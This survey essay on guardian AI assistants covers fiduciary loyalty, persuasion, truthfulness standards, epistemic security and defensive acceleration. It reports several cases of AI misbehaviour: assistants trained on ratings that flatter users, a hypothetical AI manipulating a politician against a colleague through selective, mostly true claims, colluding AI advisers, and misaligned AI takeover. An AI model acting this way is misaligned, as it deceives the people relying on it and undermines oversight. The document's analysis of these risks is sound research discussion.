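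He also doubted that the sidekick could do its main job. The AI of 2018 could detect that someone watched many diet videos, but not whether they were harming her. Dickson therefore proposed a more modest assistant that would monitor only online activity. It might alert its owner that he had spent the past 30 minutes on the same thing, or that the gadget he was about to buy had been advertised to him for days. The owner, or a friend he trusted, would decide what to do. For adults this is a better design than Harari's, since the assistant needs less data and its mistakes only lead to unnecessary messages.

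### What companies owe the people they know so much about

Harris pointed out that the law already governs some relationships in which one side knows the other's secrets. A lawyer, for example, has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest, and can lose her licence for breaking it. Harris compared Facebook to a priest who hears two billion people's confessions and earns his living by selling access to the confession booth.

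The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin had already turned this comparison into a legal theory. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2016) argued that online companies can owe their users special duties because of the information they receive from them. Balkin and Zittrain gave three reasons for treating these companies like older fiduciaries. People can hardly do without their services, the companies hold information that could hurt users, and they can monitor users far more easily than users can monitor them. Since many people resign themselves to trusting the companies, Balkin and Zittrain argued, the law should require the companies to be trustworthy.

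Balkin chose fiduciary law partly because ordinary American privacy laws can conflict with the right to free speech. Wetmachine's *Information Fiduciaries* explains that courts have extended some free speech protection to companies that use customers' data for marketing. But a lawyer who sells a client's secrets can't defend herself by calling the sale free speech. If online companies stood in a similar relationship to their users, legislators could restrict what they did with personal data on the same grounds. The companies would owe users duties of loyalty, confidentiality and care, according to Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018), Balkin applied these duties to social media companies but not to basic internet services, which he thought should be open to everyone.

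The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen agreed that dominant platforms did harm that the law should address, but thought that treating them as information fiduciaries was the wrong way to do it. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they feared that this approach "invites an enervating complacency" about the platforms' power and would lead people to give up on stronger regulation too early.

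Khan and Pozen's criticism is hard to answer when a platform depends on advertising. Most doctors can give up a conflict of interest and still earn a living, but a platform that sells attention makes its money from the conflict. A strict duty of loyalty would outlaw the platform's main business, which legislators could ban directly if they wanted to. A lax duty would let the platform keep selling access to its users while officially calling it their fiduciary. Duties of confidentiality and care would still do some good, for instance by obliging a platform to stop outsiders from taking its users' data, but on loyalty Khan and Pozen have the better argument.

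### Loyalty as a property of the assistant

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, accepted that the business model had to change. They were writing about assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and expected later versions to negotiate house purchases, advise on health and protect users from phishing and legal but exploitative scams. An AI system is loyal, in their definition, to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make the remaining ones transparent and put the user's interests first. Their main criteria were:

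- The designers should eliminate clear conflicts of interest, such as recommendations that earn money for the assistant's maker.
- If a conflict remains, the assistant should point it out where users will notice.
- Users or auditors should be able to find out what goals the assistant pursues.
- Preferably, users should be able to adjust how it trades off things like price, speed and privacy.
- Ideally, it should learn its user's values from the choices that person makes.

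Disclosure alone would not be enough. Companies would either bury the conflicts in terms of use that nobody reads or announce them so often that people clicked them away, as they do with privacy notices. The assistant's maker should instead earn money from people using the assistant, whatever it recommends. For example, Apple could include a loyal Siri in the price of an iPhone, or a company could charge a subscription. Aguirre and colleagues recognised that subscriptions might give the best protection to those who could pay most.

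They doubted that competition alone would produce loyal assistants, because consumers have often preferred speed, convenience and a low price to privacy. Legislation would help, but a court would struggle to determine a user's "best interest", especially when the user's interests conflict. They suggested separating clear cases of disloyalty from cases where loyalty is hard to judge. If an assistant makes a poor choice for its user because its maker gets a kickback, a court can recognise the wrong without a theory of what is good for the user. A ban on kickbacks would therefore be much easier to enforce than a general duty to do what is best.

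#### Loyalty and other people

A perfectly loyal assistant could harm other people. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined a man who has promised to spend his twentieth wedding anniversary with his wife, but has also promised that evening to a visiting secretary-general. His assistant resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Russell concluded that an assistant should follow moral rules that take account of the consequences for everyone.

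Aguirre and colleagues replied that a truly loyal assistant would also follow the user's manners and values. A decent man would not strand a planeload of people to save himself an awkward phone call, so an assistant that understood him would not do it either. For less decent users, they proposed requiring assistants to give other people's interests a minimum weight and to obey some hard ethical limits. They conceded that bad people would still use loyal assistants for bad purposes. Someone other than the user would have to set the minimum, so the assistant could never be loyal to the user alone.

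They were more permissive about small offences. If a passenger on the way to hospital asks a self-driving car to go five miles per hour over the limit, the assistant might remind him of the law and let him accept responsibility. Such an assistant could not also serve as the Etzionis' monitor.

#### Conflicts that remain without advertisers

A company that charges a subscription instead of selling advertising still has a conflict of interest, because it wants its customers to renew. Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement and praise highly. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, cites research that found that assistants trained this way systematically flatter users. He argues that a developer has a conflict of loyalty whenever measures of engagement, retention or satisfaction shape how an assistant treats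 its users.

Lange places the duty on the developer, who can change the assistant's personality, memory and rules at any time. In his view, a company that designs an assistant to sound attentive and caring has in effect promised to act for its user, even if the contract says otherwise. The company then owes her loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can breach these duties even if she suffers no harm. The developer of a companion app owes more than the developer of a productivity tool, but the duties also apply to a general assistant if someone has used it for months and told it a great deal about herself. Lange leaves open who would owe these duties when people run a model on their own computers.

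Khan and Pozen's objection is weaker against AI assistants than against social media. A developer can stop rewarding flattery and still sell a useful assistant, whereas a platform funded by advertising depends on selling attention. But outsiders cannot see the training data, so a breach would be much harder for them to prove than a kickback.

### When the adviser does the persuading

An assistant can learn to flatter users without anyone intending it, so the danger remains even without people who want to manipulate them. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) considered what would happen as AI got better at changing minds. Some of the tools it described extended what platforms and advertisers already did, such as testing messages on different groups and choosing what appears in news feeds. Others were new, including chatbots that argue and "coaches" that follow a conversation and tell one person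 how to persuade the other.

Kokotajlo expected these tools to improve well before AI matched humans at everything. Language models were advancing quickly, and they made it easy to measure people's opinions. A tool could also learn from millions of conversations with similar people, far more practice than any human persuader gets. He thought political and religious movements would use such tools on their own members as well as on outsiders, so beliefs would become harder to change.

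He did not think AI was likely to drive the world insane. He thought progress would probably be gradual, defences would improve too, and societies would reason modestly worse overall. But he gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment as researchers usually understood it.

By 2021 alignment researchers were paying more attention to assistants that people had chosen to trust. They reasoned that a stranger can rarely change someone's mind about anything important in one conversation, because evolution would not have left people so easy to exploit. Friends and partners have much more influence because they have time, and an assistant would also have time. Users could check that it was right about train times and recipes. They might then let it summarise their news and believe what it said about politics, which is harder to check.

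The argument that this is dangerous has three premises:

1. People will rely on AI systems for advice.
2. An adviser that people rely on shapes what they believe.
3. Competition rewards advisers for persuading people, whether or not what they say is true.

If all three hold, people will increasingly believe whatever it benefits their adviser, or its maker, to have them believe.

#### Relying on AI advice

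The first premise is easy to support. In a 2026 LessWrong post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Rushing notes that legislators' staff use AI assistants to summarise bills and prepare for debates. In January 2026 the US defence secretary announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

Relying on a good adviser is also sensible, and a guardian can protect its users only if they trust its warnings. Aguirre and colleagues described a virtuous circle in which people who trust an assistant share more information with it, which helps it serve them better. But the same information would help a disloyal assistant choose when and how to persuade them.

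Trust also makes a rare lie hard to catch. Suppose an assistant makes *n* surprising claims in a year, one of which is a deliberate lie, and its user checks *k* of them at random. The chance that she checks the lie is *k*/*n*. If she checks 10 of 200 claims, the chance is 5 per cent. She could check more, but the assistant is not much help if she has to check every answer.

#### Shaping what people believe

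Rushing illustrates the second premise with a busy politician whose AI tries to convince him, falsely, that a longtime adviser is undermining him. The AI makes the accusation in its usual helpful tone, and he listens because he once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent lately. A think tank publishes graphs showing that the adviser's foreign policy advice has been consistently bad, and constituents send angry emails. When the politician asks for arguments against the accusation, the AI gives him the weakest ones it can find.

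The AI in this story has influenced most of the politician's other sources, so he can learn very little from their agreement. It doesn't need to be eloquent, and like the honest debater with a hidden aim, it could mislead him mostly with true statements.

One critic on LessWrong answered that democracies have long survived slanted advice, even though human experts often exaggerate the threats in their own field and politicians trust them too much or too little. Rushing replied that a human adviser could not easily influence many other decision-makers at once, and that politicians still did most of the important thinking themselves. An AI, by contrast, might filter nearly everything a politician reads.

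Rushing and the critic were partly imagining different machines. Rushing meant AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. The critic was thinking of less capable systems, and agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to Rushing's kind on every question of strategy. He thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this, because the influence would come from the AI's competence. He was right about the word, but his correction makes loyalty more important, because people can learn to resist a smooth talker but have good reason to follow an adviser who is usually right.

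The comparison with human experts also suggests a remedy, since a minister can cope with biased advisers if their biases differ and they can contradict one another. Rushing recommends using AI systems with conflicting goals and placing them where they can catch each other's lies. He also warns against giving the copies of one AI a large shared memory across a government. He isn't confident that this would work, because the systems might collude or never see each other's claims, and politicians who took time to compare answers might lose to rivals who trusted their AI. Even so, a second adviser with separate sources would have given the politician in his story a chance to hear a good defence of his colleague.

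#### What competition rewards

The third premise is only partly true. Companies do have an incentive to build persuasive systems, and developers can train persuasion more easily than accuracy, because they can ask readers whether an answer persuaded them but may need an expert to check whether it is correct. An AI that sells products might learn to say whatever leads to a sale, true or false, without anyone telling it to deceive.

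But competition also punishes errors that users can detect. An assistant that sends people to the wrong airport will lose customers, however charming it is. Competition should therefore make assistants accurate on questions that users can check and agreeable on questions they can't, such as whether their politics are right or a quarrel was their own fault. If so, accurate answers to the first kind of question will give people misplaced confidence in answers to the second.

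### Standards for truthful AI

One response to the third premise is to change what developers are rewarded for. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed holding AI systems to a stricter standard of truthfulness than people. Under the law, lying usually requires an intent to deceive, a test that is hard to apply to a machine. A single AI could also tell personalised lies to millions of people, and checking its statements could take much less work than checking the statements of that many people.

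They distinguished honest systems, which say only what they believe, from truthful ones, which say only what is true. They preferred truthfulness because checking it doesn't require working out what a machine believes. An honesty rule would also let a developer profit from a system that sincerely believed falsehoods. Because no system can be right about everything, a truthfulness rule would forbid only "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard could rise as AI improved.

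Evans and colleagues rejected a rule that would ban only harmful falsehoods, because a regulator would have to trace the effects of each statement, and some victims never learn they were deceived. They suggested certification bodies to assess whether a system was reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies to rule on challenged statements. A personal assistant could then act as a guardian by filtering out messages from uncertified AI.

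Truthfulness and loyalty protect people from different things. A truthful sales assistant can mislead a customer by mentioning only the facts that favour an expensive model, while a loyal assistant might tell comforting lies, like the mind-reading robot in Asimov's story. Follow-up questions can help the customer uncover omissions. If she asks whether the assistant has left out anything that would change her mind, a truthful assistant that has left something out can't simply say no. But she has to think of asking, and a loyal assistant would have told her already.

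The main danger is that somebody has to decide what counts as true. Evans and colleagues warned that political interests might take control of the certifiers and use them for censorship and propaganda. They suggested having several competing bodies, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets. Critics who discussed *Truthful AI* online replied that Wikipedia attracts complaints of bias too, and that prediction markets only work for questions whose answers soon become known. Another critic imagined prestigious "Ministries of Truth" whose certificates would lead people to trust AI more than they should, when without certificates they might learn to be suspicious.

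*Truthfulness standards and credibility* makes a related objection. A certifier can only measure whether statements seem true to it, so developers will train their systems to make statements that seem true. The standard would work best for plain facts, where what seems true to a careful examiner usually is true. It would offer much less protection on the political and personal questions where a trusted adviser has the most room to mislead.

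### A user who wants what the guardian would block

Suppose a woman named Dana spends her nights watching a commentator who mocks the politicians she dislikes. The videos keep her up until one in the morning, and many of the stories in them are false. In January she tells her assistant to block the videos. One night in March, after a bad day at work, she asks for them anyway.

Harari's sidekick would refuse, because it treats the videos as an attack on a weakness. Dana may have wanted it to refuse in January, but she is also the person asking in March. Her clicks don't settle the matter, for the same reason that past conduct can mislead the Etzionis' ethics bot. What she said in January is better evidence, because she had thought about the problem and had no video in front of her.

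Dickson's assistant would remind Dana of the time and let her decide. Aguirre and colleagues also favoured prompting a user to reflect and then waiting for instructions. This is enough for most adults and most videos, but Dana asked for a block because she knows she ignores reminders. Her assistant could have asked her in January how firm the block should be. If she chose a 20-minute delay, it would make her wait that long in March and then play the video. It would be enforcing a rule that she made and can repeal, so it would not need to judge for itself what is good for her.

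If Dana had never asked for a block, the assistant could still tell her that a story was false and show her the evidence while the video played. Hiding the video because she is biased would be much harder to defend, because the assistant would be choosing which political arguments reached her. Rushing's politician came to believe a lie about his colleague because an AI had that kind of control over what he read.

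Dana also needs to know who profits from her decision. If the assistant's maker owns the video site, it earns money when the block comes off. A maker that sells protection from distracting videos as an extra earns money by persuading her that she is too weak to resist them on her own.

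## Epistemic security: protecting how a society comes to know things

A loyal assistant could keep Dana from believing the commentator's false stories, but her neighbours would still believe them. If the stories persuade enough people to refuse a vaccine, the next outbreak may reach her anyway. Some of the harm from false beliefs depends on how many people hold them, so protecting one person does little to prevent it.

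*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defined epistemic security (from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge) as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute and assess reliable information. The definition concerns processes, so a society can be epistemically secure while many of its members are wrong about something, provided that researchers can find the error, journalists can report it and readers can recognise a good source. A society whose members mostly hold true beliefs is still insecure if one forged broadcast could change those beliefs.

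Protecting every individual separately could make a society less secure. If each person's assistant let through only the sources that person already trusted, it would block lies from strangers, but it would also prevent a health minister from reaching people who distrusted her.

### Six invented crises

The 2020 report came out of workshops run by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. According to CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, the organisers and a varied group of professionals invented six crises: a global health emergency, a character assassination, a state fake news campaign, an economic collapse, xenophobic ethnic cleansing and "epistemic babble". For each, they identified the people and groups involved, looked for weak points in the flow of information, and worked out how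 somebody might exploit them and what might help.

They drew the health emergency as a map. Red marked hostile actors, blue marked the groups trying to end the crisis, and green marked the general public and others affected by the crisis. Lines showed who influenced whom, and yellow marked where an intervention might work. The map was meant to keep planners from making one problem worse while fixing another. For example, deleting false posts about a disease removes some of the hostile actors' messages but also gives conspiracy theorists a real case of censorship to complain about.

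Epistemic babble is a scenario in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. The Star's *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022), an essay by one of the report's authors, describes a future in which information is easy to find but nobody can tell whether any of it is reliable, so cooperation fails when the next pandemic arrives. This can happen even if people believe nothing false. In *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger imagines receiving a text message that warns of a nuclear strike and first thinking that it is probably fake. She also cites real cases in which claims that a video was fake helped to justify a coup in Gabon and clear a Malaysian cabinet minister.

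Four trends kept turning up in the scenarios:

- Adversaries and blunderers can interfere more easily. An adversary misleads people on purpose. A blunderer does it by accident or with good intentions, like a vaccine researcher whose slightly alarmist remark in an interview sets off a campaign against vaccination.
- Attention is scarce. A Dominican scholar complained of "the multitude of books" in 1255, but the internet has made the competition for attention much fiercer, and appeals to emotion often win it.
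- Closed communities form quickly and reject information that challenges their views.
- Sources are harder to judge. People trust a claim more if many others seem to believe it, and they watch a speaker's face and voice for signs of lying. Automated accounts can fake the crowd, and a deepfake (a fabricated video or recording) has none of the tics that give a liar away.

Seger and colleagues made seven recommendations. Governments should discourage people from spreading falsehoods, help people identify trustworthy sources, boost reliable information that people need for decisions, and watch for hostile campaigns during crises. They should learn to map information systems and work out on paper how they could be attacked, keep in touch with a wide range of experts, and fund research groups to train more experts. CSER's examples are mostly institutional, such as penalties for knowingly spreading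 false information and fines for news organisations that skip minimum fact-checking. These would deter some adversaries but few blunderers. The researcher in the interview, for example, believes what she is saying and doesn't run a news organisation.

AI appears in this work as a problem, because language software and recommendation algorithms make sources harder to judge. None of the seven recommendations proposes a guardian assistant. The closest is the one on identifying trustworthy sources, which gives the example of a certificate for publishers and platforms that have done all they practicably can to distribute well-founded information. Readers could use the certificate to judge a publisher, but nothing would check a particular article for them.

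### The rising threshold

In a later paper, Seger gave a reason to worry about epistemic security even if it isn't declining. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argued that it deserves priority among global catastrophic risks (the GCR of the title) because the level a society needs is rising. If *E* is the epistemic security a society has and *T* is the level it needs to prepare for and respond to the dangers it faces, the society is in trouble when

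E < T

and this can happen because *T* has gone up while *E* has stayed the same.

Vaccination makes a convenient illustration. Suppose that each infected person would infect *R* others if nobody were immune, and that a vaccine blocks all transmission. The outbreak dies out once the vaccinated share of the population exceeds

1 − 1/R

To contain a disease, two-thirds of people must accept the vaccine if *R* is 3, and nine-tenths if *R* is 10. A country in which 80 per cent of people trust the health service enough to be vaccinated will contain the first disease but not the second, even though its newspapers, platforms and habits of mind are the same in both cases.

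The argument works well here because the remedy depends on millions of voluntary decisions. Averting other catastrophes requires far fewer people to be right. Seger mentions that a well-aimed rocket might deflect an asteroid, and a space agency could launch one even if half the public thought the asteroid was a hoax. Technology can also lower the threshold. Filtering the air in schools and offices protects even people who don't believe in the virus. So *T* does not simply rise with the size of the danger. Making a society less dependent on persuasion may sometimes take less effort than making it easier to persuade.

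*E* is also probably not a single quantity. CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, a discussion of the conference where Seger presented the paper, lists three features she distinguished: how accessible information is, how safe the information environment is, and how sensitive recipients are to the quality of information. Seger said in 2022 that access was better than ever and that the problem was telling good information from bad. A country could therefore spend heavily on access and gain very little. One of the conference's organisers called epistemic security a "fix all" strategy, but this claims too much, because people can agree on every fact about climate change and still disagree about who should pay.

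Another worry is that if each new danger raises the threshold, a government can always say that its present powers over information are too weak. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, criticise researchers on existential risk for treating more and more of life, including the spread of knowledge, as something to secure. They warn that this can end in global surveillance and the policing of crimes before they happen. Seger's recommendations are far less extreme. Buzzell (2023), a philosophy dissertation, calls for an ethics of "cognitive security" to examine how democratic states in particular use their powers over information.

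### A bank run and three other crises

In September 2025 the British think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, brought together 30 experts from industry, universities and government to repeat the exercise. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger et al., 2026) reported the results the following January. In one of the four new scenarios, deepfakes are used to blame a minority for a far-right chemical attack. In another, corrupted digital records and evidence nobody can verify bring down the legal system. In a third, a foreign technology superpower uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

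The fourth is a financial crash, which Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, sets out in some detail:

1. Hostile states gradually spread exaggerated but plausible reports about British banks.
2. Small, real thefts from bank accounts come to light. The campaign presents them as evidence of a cover-up, and official reassurances stop working.
3. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, with the help of deepfakes of trusted financial figures.
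4. Customers move so much money at once that the banks' systems buckle.
5. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, which people take as confirmation that the banks are collapsing.

Much of this has precedents. In 2019 false rumours about Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp, and customers withdrew their money although the bank was solvent. The rumours drew on a real fall in its share price. A deepfake of Martin Lewis, a well-known British personal finance adviser, persuaded one person to invest £76,000 in a fund that did not exist.

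A personal guardian could have saved the victim of the Lewis deepfake, but it would be much less useful in the bank run. Suppose a bank can pay out a fifth of its deposits in a day, and Dana's assistant tells her, correctly, that the rumour about it is false. If she expects more than a fifth of the money to leave anyway, she should still withdraw hers, because a solvent bank can run out of cash. She needs to know that the other customers also know the rumour is false, and her assistant can't establish that by advising her privately. A correction would help more if everyone saw it and knew that everyone else had seen it. Deposit insurance would also help more, because it gives her less reason to care what the others believe.

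Seger says the method has been predictive, since similar work anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and events like the riots that followed an attack in Southport in 2024. Officials were slow to release information after the attack, and invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime. The pandemic scenario does look prescient. It dates from 2018 and included speculation about the disease's origin, according to the newsletter Distillations/Constellations' *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026). But a set of six broad disasters is likely to contain one that resembles the next real one, so the scenarios are better evidence about how a crisis might unfold than about which crisis to expect.

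The 2026 study also ended with seven items, this time areas for government action: local and regional news, media literacy, proof of where content comes from, cybersecurity, management of AI risks, crisis protocols for online platforms, and the government's own preparedness. Earlier work by Demos (2025) had covered several of these areas, calling for clearer responsibility within government and support for the domestic supply of information.

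| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Six, including a pandemic and epistemic babble | Four, including a bank run and a legal breakdown |
| AI as a threat | Recommendation algorithms and language software | Deepfakes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and distorted knowledge |
| Main emphasis | Methods to develop and experts to train | Institutions and infrastructure to strengthen |
| Help in judging information | Certificates for responsible publishers | Media literacy, digital signatures and watermarks |
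| Guardian assistant among the seven items | No | No |

The shift towards institutions makes sense after COVID-19 and Southport, because a local reporter whom people already know can answer a rumour within hours, much faster than a research programme can. The omission of guardian assistants is more surprising in 2026, when more than a billion people were using AI. Digital signatures can show that a video came from the BBC but not that its report is true, so viewers have to judge that themselves.

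Other researchers do give AI a protective role. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that could serve as an "epistemic backstop" against some kinds of manipulation and help the less informed side in high-stakes dealings. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which has 30 authors including Seger, concludes that AI could be an unprecedented means of improving how people form beliefs, but won't be one by default. It warns that people may stop thinking for themselves once a machine does it for them, and a guardian that judged every claim could have that effect.

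### Why AI advice might prevent an AI takeover

The case for building such tools came largely from people worried about misaligned AI. Lukas Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Very few people want a misaligned AI to seize power by force.
2. If one does, the likeliest reason is that people underestimated a risk that turned out to be real.
3. Excellent analysis of that risk, if people trusted it, would correct the mistake.

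Trusted AI advice would therefore make a takeover considerably less likely.

The second step leaves out competition. A company may understand the danger and carry on because it expects a rival to continue even if it stops. Advice alone won't stop it, but Finnveden adds that AI could help design treaties and ways to monitor them, which would give the company some assurance about its rivals.

The third step looks circular, since it asks people to trust an AI about whether AI can be trusted. Finnveden has two answers. Developers might succeed in aligning today's systems and still worry about more capable ones. Or people might be able to rely on an AI for questions where they can spot-check its answers, while still fearing that it could turn on them later. Both answers are reasonable, but the second applies to fewer questions than it seems to, because whether a future system will behave well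 is one of the hardest things to spot-check. He also suggests having the AI write a long justification in which people can check each step, so that its reasons for writing it would matter less.

Another problem is who produces the advice. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* points out that developers will have an incentive to train away any concerns their systems express about AI development. Aguirre and colleagues worried about the same conflict of interest in a shopping assistant, but much more is at stake here. Finnveden proposes that developers describe their training methods credibly enough for outsiders to look for bias. But in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* he recommends demonstrating the value of AI advice to the leading companies and to governments first, because they will have the best models. If they do, the organisations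 best able to produce the advice will also have the most reason to distort it.

He thinks the work is urgent partly because nobody yet knows which side AI's answers will favor in many disputes. People on both sides might agree now that a method is reliable and promise to give its answers some weight, but once the answers are known, whoever dislikes them has a reason to call the method unreliable. Reputations also take years to build, so an institution that people will need to trust in a crisis has to start early. And AI may learn to invent dangerous technology before it learns to give good policy advice, because it is faster and easier to test whether an invention works than to grade advice.

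### Five sketches for collective epistemics

In December 2025 Forethought described five tools that could use existing or near-term AI to help people work out together what to trust:

- *Community notes for everything* would extend a feature of the social network X to the rest of the web. An AI would write a short correction beside a misleading claim, and a second system would predict whether readers with different views would find it helpful. Forethought puts the cost at 1 to 10 cents for a text the length of a tweet, which is trivial if thousands of people read it.
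- *Rhetoric highlighting* would underline loaded language, selective quotation and citations that don't support the claim. Running it on everything a person reads could take 3 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for each hour of reading. That would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds.
- *Reliability tracking* would show how well a public figure's past statements have held up.
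- *Epistemic virtue evaluations* would test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation. One test swaps the company or ideology attached to a position, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the AI's verdict changes.
- *Provenance tracing* would follow a claim back through its citations to the original data. Errors would accumulate on the way. If an AI judged each link correctly 95 per cent of the time, it would get a whole chain of ten links right only about 60 per cent of the time.

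Reliability tracking is the clearest example of how such a tool would work and where it might go wrong. Suppose a voter wants to know whether to believe a health minister's latest promise. The software collects a dated sample of the minister's public statements and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It checks the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the minister did. The voter then sees a separate score for each type, and perhaps a note that the minister is reliable about hospital budgets but tends to overpromise on waiting times.

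Politicians are often vague, and Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible meanings of a vague statement. If the minister said that waiting lists would fall "soon", the software might give a weight of 0.6 to "within a year" and 0.4 to "within three years". If the lists fell only in the third year, the prediction would score

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

The weights are a judgement, and different weights could have made the minister look much better or worse. Sampling adds uncertainty too. If she kept 70 of 100 sampled promises, her score is 70 per cent with a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the score doesn't justify preferring her to a rival on 65. A larger sample would narrow the margin but cost more, and Forethought already estimates the cost at anywhere from a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person assessed.

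Public figures would also try to game the score, for instance by saying only safe and boring things or by deleting predictions that turned out wrong. Forethought proposes keeping separate tallies of who says interesting things and who deletes past statements.

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing how people behave when they know the tool exists. A speaker who gains *g* from a lie, gets caught with probability *p* and then loses *L* has a reason to lie if

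g > p × L

*L* is large in a society where most people are honest, because a known lie is a scandal, and small where lying is common, because nobody is surprised. Either state can sustain itself, and Forethought hopes that making claims easier to check will push societies towards the honest one. Everyone would then benefit, including people who never looked at a score.

But the tools mainly raise *p*, which may already be high for prominent politicians because fact-checkers go through their speeches within hours. If their supporters don't mind false statements, *L* stays near zero and better checking changes little. *AI for epistemics* similarly suggests that most of the task may be getting people to want accuracy. The tools look more promising for checking people whose mistakes cost their audiences money. Forethought suggests selling investors ratings of companies' statements.

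### The power to rate

A service that attached reliability warnings to politicians, newspapers and scientists in every browser would have enormous influence. A small bias in its model would skew millions of judgements in the same direction, and any government or owner would be tempted to take control of it. Critics of truthfulness standards for AI had already imagined "Ministries of Truth", and this service would resemble one that rated people.

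Forethought treats the problem mainly as one of trust. It expects lawsuits, and it expects unreliable sources to attack the ratings and perhaps set up rival ones. It proposes publishing the method, letting people inspect individual assessments, labelling controversial subjects, and letting users choose which sources count as authorities. An open method would make crude favouritism easy to expose, because anyone could run the same statement through the software with the speaker's party changed and publish any difference in the results.

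Letting users choose the authorities takes power away from the rater, but it also defeats part of the tool's purpose. A man who thinks vaccines are dangerous will pick authorities who agree with him, and the software will then label the health minister a liar. Its scores will support what his closed community already believes.

Community notes require agreement among readers who usually disagree, so no single camp can impose a correction. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) reports that major platforms are adopting such systems as an alternative to top-down fact-checking. Because these systems depend on agreement between camps, they publish no correction on the questions where the camps are furthest apart, and they do not protect against errors that the camps share.

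The reply is strongest for predictions and promises. If the hospital figures are honest, readers can check whether waiting lists fell by a certain date, whichever experts they prefer. There may be no neutral standard to publish for disputed factual claims. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* lists "epistemic misalignment" as one of the two biggest risks of rapid progress on these tools, and traces it to the difficulty of establishing ground truth. A cautious service could score only statements that events have already confirmed or refuted. It would have little to tell the man about vaccine safety, but he would have less reason to switch it off.

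## Defensive acceleration and the AI that argues on your side

Vitalik Buterin distrusts central protectors of all kinds, whether they rate the news or, like the AI Nanny, police the world. His alternative is defensive acceleration (d/acc), a programme to speed up technologies that make people harder to harm without putting anyone in charge of them. Guardian assistants had little part in it at first, but by 2025 he wanted each person to have one that could counter a superintelligent persuader.

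### What the "d" stands for

Buterin set out defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in praise of technology and markets. A movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, wanted technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shared much of its enthusiasm, but thought that the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and that the profit motive alone would not lead in the right direction. The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, and also for decentralisation, democracy and "differential", meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others.

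He uses Switzerland to explain the link between defence and democracy. The country leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and it has survived among stronger neighbours partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Technology can offer similar protection. Secure computers give governments less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and quick access to vaccines gives them less reason to punish people who spread a disease.

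In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explained what goes wrong when a programme leaves out defence, decentralisation or progress. Decentralised progress without defence gives everybody dangerous tools, until there is a catastrophe or somebody takes over as permanent protector. If defence is centralised, the protector may itself be the danger. Defence that tries to stop progress gives an advantage to whoever cheats.

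Buterin also had some evidence that people dislike central protectors. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would rather have one group monopolise highly advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay every time, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. But people who answer his polls are unlikely to be typical.

### The debt to Bostrom

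The principle behind d/acc is about two decades older. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments probably can't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons spread. Oxford researchers later restated the principle in *Differential technology development*, citing low-emission technologies as an example of progress that reduces another technology's risks.

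Buterin described d/acc as a rebranding of this idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. The new emphasis leads to considerably different policies. Bostrom thought surveillance technology was worth pursuing vigorously because it makes rules easier to enforce, and that a coalition might have to use force against a country that refused to control a dangerous technology. He also saw an advantage in responsible countries doing research that helps attackers and defenders equally. Buterin is uneasy about any plan that relies on the leading military power being one of the good guys, now and in the future.

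They also differed on when superintelligence should arrive. Bostrom wanted it early because it could advise on policy and help develop defences against other technologies. Buterin would prefer it later, so that people have time to build defences first.

### Four kinds of defence

| Kind | Main threat | Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, self-sufficient local infrastructure |
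| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, ultraviolet lamps, early detection, fast vaccines |
| Cyber | Hackers | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, cryptography |
| Info | Deception and manipulation | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings |

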